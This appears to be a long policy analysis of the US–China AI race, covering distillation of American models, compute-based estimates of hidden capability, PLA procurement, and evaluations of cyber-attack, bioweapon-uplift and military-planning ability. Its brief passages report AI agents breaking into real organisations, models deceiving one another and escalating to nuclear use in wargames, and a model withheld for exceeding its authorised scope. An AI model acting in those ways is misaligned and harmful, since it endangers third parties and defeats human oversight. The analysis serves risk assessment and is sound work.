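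Distillation is more one-sided, because the leader has no stronger model whose outputs it could train on. It saves computing mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, its developer runs 100 attempts to get one good solution. A company that distills the finished model may get a similar solution by requesting one answer. According to the Hindustan Times article, American firms now use more than half their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so distillation can save more than it used to.

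Distillation campaigns have grown quickly. Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. In September, Anthropic reported that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation bypasses the security protecting a model's weights, and that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a skill, others can freely distill it again.

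How much this is worth is much less clear. Epoch AI looked at what happened when DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. The apparent saving in compute was several-fold on GPQA, the science test, but more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Shrinking the student model affected the tests very differently too:

| | MATH | GPQA | AIME (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
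| R1, the teacher | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

Epoch warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse in general. On MATH alone, the smallest student model seems to have kept most of its teacher's ability. Epoch guesses that distillation saves several-fold on a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold.

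Some people who follow model training closely think distillation matters less than even this debate suggests. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says outputs from frontier models are a very good way to start training a model to reason, but not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely effect of the campaigns Anthropic first reported "very mixed", partly because outsiders don't know how much other use went untracked.

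### The estimate of 13 to 14 months

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if their developers couldn't follow American models. It adds the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation to Epoch's average lag of seven months. 80,000 Hours equates the same benefit to having four times as many chips. The two estimates are consistent, because quadrupling the follower's chips reduces a 16-fold gap in chips to fourfold, which halves the lag at IFP's rate.

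In IFP's figures, compute alone predicts 13 months and distillation removes 6.5. The remaining 6.5 is very close to Epoch's measured seven, but this match is weaker evidence for IFP's figures than it looks. IFP based the distillation figure on scarce evidence such as the R1 experiments, and "several-fold" covers a wide range. If distillation were equivalent to having twice as many chips, it would remove about three months, and if it were equivalent to having eight times as many, it would remove nearly ten. A different compute ratio would also change the result.

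The estimate could be too low. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's wake, because Chinese companies also benefit from stolen secrets, published research and training data that gets cheaper after a few months. Epoch's seven-month figure measures the gap between public releases, and ChinaTalk thinks American companies have another two months of lead because they hold back their best models. Including those two months would bring the total above 15 months. The estimate could be too high if Chinese companies that lost access to American outputs replaced them with more reinforcement learning of their own. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but the article puts the lag at three to six months, so doubling it gives at most a year.

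Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning protects coding skills least, since customers still see the code it writes and the tools it uses. If distillation shortens the lag by 6.5 months and the defences hold, the lag should grow. But it can grow by at most one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops completely, so the full effect would take at least half a year to appear. Washington also restricted chip rentals that autumn. Ahmed attributes a lag that may reach nine months to both changes, but the total can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

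Chris McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, relays the White House's claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model using banned American chips in Thailand and data distilled from American models. If that is true, an analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have missed the ones in Thailand, and an analyst who looked only at K3's benchmark scores could not have told that American chips or models were involved.

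### How many copies can run

A benchmark score measures how well one copy of a model performs, while the number of chips determines how many copies can work at once. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends directly on a country's compute.

Suppose a country sets aside 100,000 chips to run a model. Assume that each running copy, or instance, needs eight chips and can handle 50 sessions at once, where a session is one user's conversation or one automated task. Then:

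100,000 / 8 × 50 = 625,000 sessions

All three inputs are illustrative. A larger model that needed 32 chips per instance could run only about 156,000 sessions on the same hardware, even if it scored higher on benchmarks.

Hardware counts and benchmark scores give such different impressions mainly because the number of sessions a country can run rises in proportion to its chips, whereas model quality rises much more slowly. A country with 16 times as many chips could run 10 million sessions of the original model. At IFP's rate, doubling training compute gains a little over three months, so a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of only 13 months.

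The value of extra sessions depends on the job. Someone who needs one well-written attack program cares mostly about the quality of the model, but someone searching millions of lines of code for flaws can use as many sessions as the available chips can run.

Extra sessions can also partly make up for lower quality. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds half the time needs only three attempts for about the same chance, so the weaker model needs nearly seven times as many. Repeated attempts help only if failures are harmless, someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and the weaker model can do the task at least some of the time.

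China's chip supply limits how many copies of their models Chinese companies can run for their own research while also serving customers and training the next model, though it doesn't limit the use of Chinese open-weight models abroad. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to use more AI systems in their research, which could widen the gap in quality even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

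### Can outsiders tell military use from civilian use?

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe studied why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. For each of 24 technologies, they asked how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, outsiders have to monitor more closely to catch a violation. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will also see many unrelated military and commercial secrets, so governments won't want to let them in.

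| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and later satellites: almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964, the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so the Americans demanded inspections before they would freeze missile numbers, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept their missiles in silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites. The Americans could tell them apart from above and stopped asking for inspections. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to tell apart from repair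 spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, since they think outsiders would need to examine a system's inner workings to recognise a military use. They left components such as microprocessors out of their 24 cases, so applying the argument to chips extends their work. The argument fits chips well in some ways, because a military chip can be identical to one in a bank's data centre, and inspectors in a commercial data centre might learn trade secrets. But outsiders can estimate how many chips there are without knowing who uses them. A treaty that capped all large clusters wouldn't need to separate military from civilian chips, though its inspectors could still see trade secrets. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally,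 without needing another government's permission.

The argument applies even better to how models are used. The same weights can repair a bank's software or attack it, depending on the instructions. Testers measured GLM-5.2's cyber skills without an inspection, but a Chinese military unit could be running a copy on a closed network without leaving any sign that a tester or a satellite could detect.

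## Inferring what has not been released

Testers can't examine a model a company keeps to itself, a version an army has adapted, or a model a state has trained in secret. Analysts can still roughly estimate the limits of such a model's capabilities and how long companies usually hold models back, and they can look for traces of a secret project.

### A floor and a ceiling

The Chinese army can use any model that the public can download, so its AI capabilities are at least those of the best released model. In autumn 2026, its capabilities for cyber attacks were therefore at least those of GLM-5.3, which CAISI estimated was about four months behind the best American models. The army could exceed that level with further training and better tools.

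Known compute suggests a ceiling. Satellites might miss a deliberately concealed site of up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it ran at 35% utilisation for 90 days, it could do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly seven times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1. A concealed site of 10,000 could do a tenth as much, somewhat less than the o1 estimate.

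But a secret project could use part of a commercial data centre that everyone knows about. If all of China's AI chips at the end of 2025, about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, had worked on one run for 90 days, they could have done about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody would do this, because Chinese companies would have had to shut down their services. But an analyst who doesn't know what the chips are doing will still struggle to rule out a run a tenth that size. This ceiling on operations also doesn't cap capability, because a project with better methods or distilled data gets more capability from the same number of operations.

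A capability ceiling estimated from compute would not hold if model weights were stolen. A thief who copies an American model needs only enough chips to run it, not to train it. At eight chips a copy, 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies. The limit on the thief's capability would become the best model on any American company's servers, released or not. Analysts should treat theft as a separate scenario with its own probability, because widening the compute estimate to cover it would make that estimate useless.

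### How long American companies hold models back

American companies provide the best evidence on how long a model stays private, because they sometimes show what it can do before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, so staff may use a model before any customer can.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, reported results that an internal version of Astra had obtained on ten old problems. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by another internal model. OpenAI called that model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). It was therefore wrong,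 within a week of Astra's release, to assume that Astra was OpenAI's best model.

OpenAI decided in late September not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do, evaluated an early version in March.

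| Model | First dated sign of it | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Restricted access | None to measure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August | From 3 September | At least 33 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Never | None to measure |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 8 September | Not by 31 October | At least 53 days |

The two measured intervals are minimums, because the company had each model before announcing it. They fit ChinaTalk's guess that American companies are about two months ahead of what they release, but two cases can't establish an average. Companies also choose which models to publicize, so the table would omit any model that OpenAI never mentioned.

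A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence about a hidden model because experts can check it without running the model. It still doesn't establish how often the model succeeds. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results in August, but Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. The mathematics model's output gives a slightly better idea of the success rate. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, according to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026). Even if each family solved a different problem, the published results cover fewer than one in ten of the problems, but the model may have solved more, since OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

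Results also depend on the budget. ClawBeat puts the Navier–Stokes effort at about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, or about a century of work by one agent. An outsider with the same model and an ordinary budget might make no progress.

Outsiders can't always check the proofs either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the computer-checked version of its proof, though Hansen thinks the computer-checked version does solve the problem. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about another famous problem. It kept the text private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so for now outsiders have only the company's claim.

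### Would Chinese companies wait as long?

Nobody has comparable dates for Chinese companies. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and wide adoption then helps them improve the models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper published by a US congressional commission on China. A company that depends on adoption has a reason to release quickly, and one that trails the leaders also gives away less by releasing.

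But a model that was unusually good at breaking into networks might interest the Chinese government enough for it to stop the release. The interval could then be short for most models and very long for the few that matter most to an intelligence agency.

The difference affects the capability lag. If both countries are progressing steadily, then:

lag between internal models = lag between released models + American interval − Chinese interval

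Suppose China's released models trail America's by seven months, and American companies release their models two months after building them. If Chinese companies release theirs immediately, the lag between the two countries' internal models is nine months. If they also wait two months, the lag is seven months, and if they wait six, it is three. These cases can't be distinguished by testing released models.

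### What procurement notices and patents reveal

Armies that buy from ordinary companies have to tell them what they want. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests and extract the main details, then read a large subset themselves.

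They found the PLA experimenting in almost every area they examined. It wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because it considers its officers weak at this. Many requests concerned finding American ships and submarines. Others were for software to create or detect deepfakes, and one was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

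A request can also suggest what the buyer lacks. If the PLA asked for a way to control 80 aircraft in 2024, it probably didn't have a satisfactory one. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation. Most should have succeeded or failed by late 2026, but the requests can't show which.

The dataset contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons, so it's a poor place to look for a secret frontier model. Probasco and colleagues didn't count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. They omit citations to individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, so readers can't easily check the quotations.

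Contract awards are slightly stronger evidence, because a supplier has agreed to do the work. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* describes an earlier CSET study of 2,857 award notices from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won more than once. Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership, so analysts who watched only the big state arms companies would have missed most of them.

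Procurement records can also show how fast the army takes up a new model. DeepSeek became famous around the start of 2025, and its technology was appearing in military procurement records by the end of February, according to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*. The article draws on a study by the security company Recorded Future, whose analysts often saw the army buying models and servers but couldn't tell why.

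Patents and journal articles contain more technical detail, but their authors have reasons to exaggerate. The Decoder summarises a Reuters review from October 2025 in which researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that takes human planners 48 hours. Even if the system is that fast, its plans could be poor. The same review found 35 patent filings that mention Nvidia's A100 chip. These filings are better evidence because the applicants had little to gain from naming a banned chip.

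Published research on a military model may reveal little about it, as a 2024 case shows. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang describe ChatBIT, a model that PLA-linked researchers built from an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama and 100,000 military dialogue records. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't define capability or say whether ChatBIT was in service.

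Staff movements could also provide a warning. If several leading researchers left their companies, stopped publishing and took jobs they wouldn't describe, an analyst would have reason to investigate where they went. One such departure means very little, because people change jobs for many reasons and companies often stop their staff from publishing.

### Are American models training Chinese military ones?

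In early August 2026, news outlets reported that Chinese military researchers were training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The story began with *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published on 30 July. Reuters verified the papers it cites and added about two dozen cases. The Reuters article, which NDTV carried as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, refers to a total of more than 80 papers and patents.

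The clearest example comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing, where researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung, apparently discussing the same work, thinks the researchers may belong to the Rocket Force. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies social media posts.

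This is good evidence that people linked to the Chinese military have used American models in this way, but weak evidence of a dangerous capability. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of the models Anthropic released in early 2024. Cheung explains that papers appear one to two years after the work, so they show only a lower bound on Chinese capabilities. That's fair, but the Chinese military can download GLM-5.3, which already puts the lower bound much higher.

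The figure of 80 is also a misleading measure of how often this happens, because some of the cases have no apparent connection with American models. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, for example, used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. Neither Cheung nor Reuters says how many of the papers involved an American model.

Cheung overstates what some of his sources show. He presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide where a distilled model came from, but its title and his own footnote indicate that it is about planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together. Three of his other footnotes cite the wrong papers. He or an editor apparently swapped them, probably by mistake, but this makes the evidence harder to check.

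Cheung concludes that distillation of Western models is not decisive for Chinese AI. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), a less careful retelling, claimed that distillation had given China numerous models that match OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. The Reuters article contains no such finding, and it quotes a data company's co-founder saying that distilled models remain less capable than the models they are distilled from.

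Of the four claims at the start, the papers support the one about access. A few describe systems meant for military networks or drones, which is a step towards fielding, but a paper about a prototype doesn't show that any unit uses it.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret frontier project, then searches and finds nothing. The more likely the search was to find a project that existed, the more the analyst should lower the estimate.

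If 100 of 1,000 situations like this one involve a real project, a search that detects 80% of projects finds 80 and misses 20. Assuming it raises no false alarms, it also finds nothing in the 900 situations without a project. A project therefore exists in 20 of the 920 situations where the search finds nothing, or about 2%. If the search detects only 30% of projects, it misses 70, and the chance that a project exists when it finds nothing is 70 in 970, or about 7%.

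In general, if *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the chance of detecting a real project, the probability after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance of detecting a real project | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 17% |
| 30% | 7% | 41% |

People who disagree about the starting probability will still disagree after an empty search, even a good one. The detection rate is also a guess, and it depends on the kind of project. A new site with a million chips would be hard to miss. A project that borrows chips in a commercial data centre might escape most searches. A unit that adapts an open-weight model on a closed network might leave no trace, so an empty search would barely lower the probability that one exists.

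More searching helps only if it covers new sources. Two independent searches that each detect 30% of projects would together miss 49%, so finding nothing in either would reduce the 10% probability to about 5%. If both rely on the same published procurement notices, the second may add nothing. Recorded Future's analysts also found that China had tightened control over such information, so finding nothing in public records is now weaker evidence that no project exists than it used to be.

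A lack of evidence makes a secret project more likely only if that lack is more likely when the project exists than when it doesn't. This can happen when something that used to be visible disappears. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. He was right, but his guess relied on knowing what American physicists normally published. Team B treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet submarine detector as ominous without a similar change to point to.

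### Hiding and showing off

The search calculation also treats the rival as passive, when it may be hiding a capability or pretending to have one. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain when a state should do each. A weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but some weapons stop working once the rival knows how they work. The decision therefore depends on whether the capability is unique and whether the rival could easily counter it.

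In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can potentially be duplicated and the rival may struggle to counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called Canopy Wing to disrupt Soviet military command systems. Concealing it made sense because it was unusual and the Soviets could fix the weaknesses fairly easily once they knew about them. In contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration exposed their lies about the attack by revealing that it had intercepted their air defence communications. The United States lost little by doing this, because other sources could provide similar intelligence and the Soviets would be slow to change their procedures.

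Their argument suggests that, in AI, states will hide particular attacks and advertise general skill. If a model has found an unknown flaw in a rival's software, revealing the flaw lets the rival patch it. Skill at mathematics or programming is easier to reveal, because other companies have similar models and nobody can patch against it. Public evidence is therefore likely to miss more of a rival's cyber capability than of its general capability.

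A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed them false technical information. OpenAI does something similar, without the false information, when it publishes proofs but doesn't release the model. Even partial disclosure can help rivals copy a technology, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues discuss in *Correspondence* (2020).

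Rivals also exaggerate their capabilities. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, argues that China and Russia have selectively disclosed advanced capabilities to influence the United States and its allies. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their weapons and antennas on deck, while superior American ships kept their missiles out of sight. He thinks China's modern destroyers are similarly hard to judge from the outside.

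The capabilities of an open-weight model are much harder to exaggerate than those of a destroyer, because anyone can test the model. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was on par with Claude Fable 5, and outsiders could check that claim once the company had published the weights. But a company can publish one model's weights and still keep a better model in reserve.

Hiding a model also has a military disadvantage. Holmes points out that a secret weapon may perform badly because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. A model restricted to a few cleared officers would have the same problem, and they might find its faults only during an operation.

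## From test scores to military effect

A benchmark score is better evidence of military effect when the test closely resembles the job. A simulated computer network is a lot like a real one, but a written biology exam is much less like laboratory work. A test of a language model provides almost no evidence about whether a drone will keep flying when somebody jams its radio.

### Breaking into computer networks

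UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The AI model being tested starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 ten attempts at this range, each with up to 100 million tokens. The table compares its results with those of other models. The April figures for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview come from UK AISI, and the average for Opus 4.6 comes from The Decoder. The May figure comes from a UK AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

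| Model | Results published in 2026 | Average steps out of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

In May, the newer Mythos version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder reports that no model had completed the range before.

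K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about five months earlier. The best American models got less than twice as far as K3 on average, but they finished six or seven times as often. Long chains of steps produce this kind of difference. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, *p*, and one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then *p*³². To finish 10% of the time, a model needs a *p* of about 93%, and to finish 70% of the time it needs about 99%. A model that becomes slightly more reliable at each step can therefore go from rarely finishing to usually finishing. The assumption is crude, because some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry a step. Under this assumption, a model with a *p* of 93% would complete only about 12 steps on average, but K3 completed 17.

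Ten attempts is also a small sample, so one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The forecasting question suggested at the start required five completions in ten and would have resolved "no" on this result, but K3 might do somewhat better or worse in another ten attempts.

The two institutes also ran K3 on ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't see. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never reached that stage in 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32.2% with partial progress included,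 and the American models scored 76.2%. If K3 had a 7% chance of success on each task, it would fail all 41 only about one time in 20, so its real success rate on such tasks is probably below 7%.

A model that can't write a full browser exploit can still take over a badly protected network, because the attack may not require one. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it and gives it initial access.

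The range makes this easier than it would often be in reality. It has no defenders and no defensive software, the designers deliberately left a path through it, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms. The last point matters most for a model that fails nine times in ten. Without alarms, an attacker can simply keep trying. Now suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 50% chance that the target notices and shuts the attacker out for good. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, the chance of ever getting in is

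0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

The same formula gives about 82% for a model that succeeds 70% of the time. Defenders who react to alarms therefore hurt the weaker model much more, so a test without such defenders understates the gap between the models.

The artificial range is not a good reason to dismiss the results, because in 2026 AI agents that American laboratories were testing broke into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) described one of these incidents, at Hugging Face, as bigger news that week than the argument between Washington and Beijing over whose models other countries should use. Real networks with security staff evidently don't always stop such agents. But the agents ran on American models, and breaking into some organisation is easier than breaking into a particular one. A criminal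 can choose the weakest victim, while a military unit may need to disable a specific air defence network on a particular night.

Some sceptics also point out, in a debate that Epoch AI reviews, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it's weaker than it sounds, because ordinary customers get the American models with the safeguards that testers switch off. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the evaluation, and anyone can now download its weights. K3 may therefore be easier to misuse than the American models, even though it is less capable.

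*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI, argues that governments should focus more on what Chinese models can do and less on how far they trail American ones. Remler thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. The range results support his view. A hospital can't judge its own safety from a score of 17 against 28.5, but a model that can take over a small network in one of ten attempts is a problem for any hospital with a similar network. Remler wrote in June that Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex attacks but might stop needing it sometime in 2026, and a month later K3 finished the range at least once.

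### Helping a novice in a biology laboratory

Remler uses a written test to judge biological risk. On the Virology Capabilities Test, DeepSeek's R1 answered 38.6% of the text-only questions correctly, compared with a human average of 22.6%. He concludes that R1 can solve laboratory problems better than trained virologists. The score shows that R1 is better at answering those questions, but not whether it helps anyone in a laboratory. One large experiment has tested whether AI models provide such help, though it used American models.

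Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Together, the tasks imitated the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

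The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The models' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly because they did well on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same test Remler relies on.

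The study recorded only nine successes, too few to show whether the models helped. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If three more people in the AI group had finished, AI would have appeared to help. There were far fewer successes than expected, and the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The partial results were better in the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and a larger share succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is less trustworthy than the main result.

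Several observations help explain the gap between test scores and laboratory performance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Among participants with AI, those who used it more did no better at growing cells. Two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

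In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, compared with 12% of the others. They overestimated how many novices would finish even without AI, and they expected AI to more than double the rate. An analyst who infers the probability of an attack directly from a virology score could easily make the same mistake.

The models are now more than a year out of date, and no similar laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Newer models may give fewer wrong sequences, and people are getting better at using them. The trial is also a poor guide to what a government could do. A state weapons programme would employ trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The trial doesn't show whether they would gain more from AI than novices do, because they can use its advice, or less, because they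 already know most of it. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a state could do more easily than an individual.

### Planning an operation

Staff officers spend much of their time reading and writing documents, so their work might suit a language model. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in American military planning where the staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. They wrote ten fictional crises involving real countries, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. For each crisis, a model had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words, which another model graded against a list of requirements written by military planners. There were 1,257 requirements across the ten crises.

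The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. The sixteen models in the main comparison met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, but only 33% of those that needed a judgment not stated in any document. Most failures were omissions. In one crisis over Cuba, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer skimming that brief would probably notice nothing wrong, but the staff would still have to find out which governments had agreed.

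Every brief also contained three to five errors that the planners had listed in advance, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. About two per brief were critical.

The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 did well on MA-Bench, scoring 0.505 on a weighted scale where a perfect brief gets 1. Opus 5 scored 0.514 and Muse Spark scored 0.574. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the test can't reliably separate GLM-5.3 from Opus 5. The cyber range shows a much larger gap between Chinese and American models, but the Chinese model tested there was K3, not GLM-5.3. Before MA-Bench existed, Remler judged Chinese models good enough for selective use in planning and intelligence analysis because they scored around 50% on a difficult software test where American models scored above 55%. MA-Bench is better evidence for that judgment because it tests something closer to that work.

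It still covers only one step of planning, as the American military does it, and the Chinese army has its own procedures. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team would need a week or more to write each one, so nobody knows whether a staff officer would score higher than 62%. The four planners who checked the grading agreed with one another only moderately.

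The US Air Force has compared AI systems with people on a narrower task and published results much more favorable to the AI systems. In an exercise called DASH-3, AI systems took under a minute to produce possible courses of action that accounted for fuel, timing, risk and routes. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best systems' plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable.

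Those two percentages aren't quite comparable, since one describes the best machines and the other describes people in general. An earlier exercise, DASH-2, went less well. AI produced plans about 400 times faster than staff did, but some of them wouldn't have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted DASH-3 with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software had made subtle errors.

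The Air Force results and MA-Bench can both be right. A computer can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target and return. The Cuba scenario required a staff to notice that protecting civilians might conflict with preparing to overthrow their government, which is much harder to check. Faster planning also helps little unless planning was the slow part. If a commander takes two hours to approve a plan, cutting the planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole process by about 13%.

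### What wargames reveal

In a wargame, players take the roles of opposing leaders or commanders, and their choices shape what happens next. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

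The models sometimes deceived each other, and none ever chose to make a concession or withdraw. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They add that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

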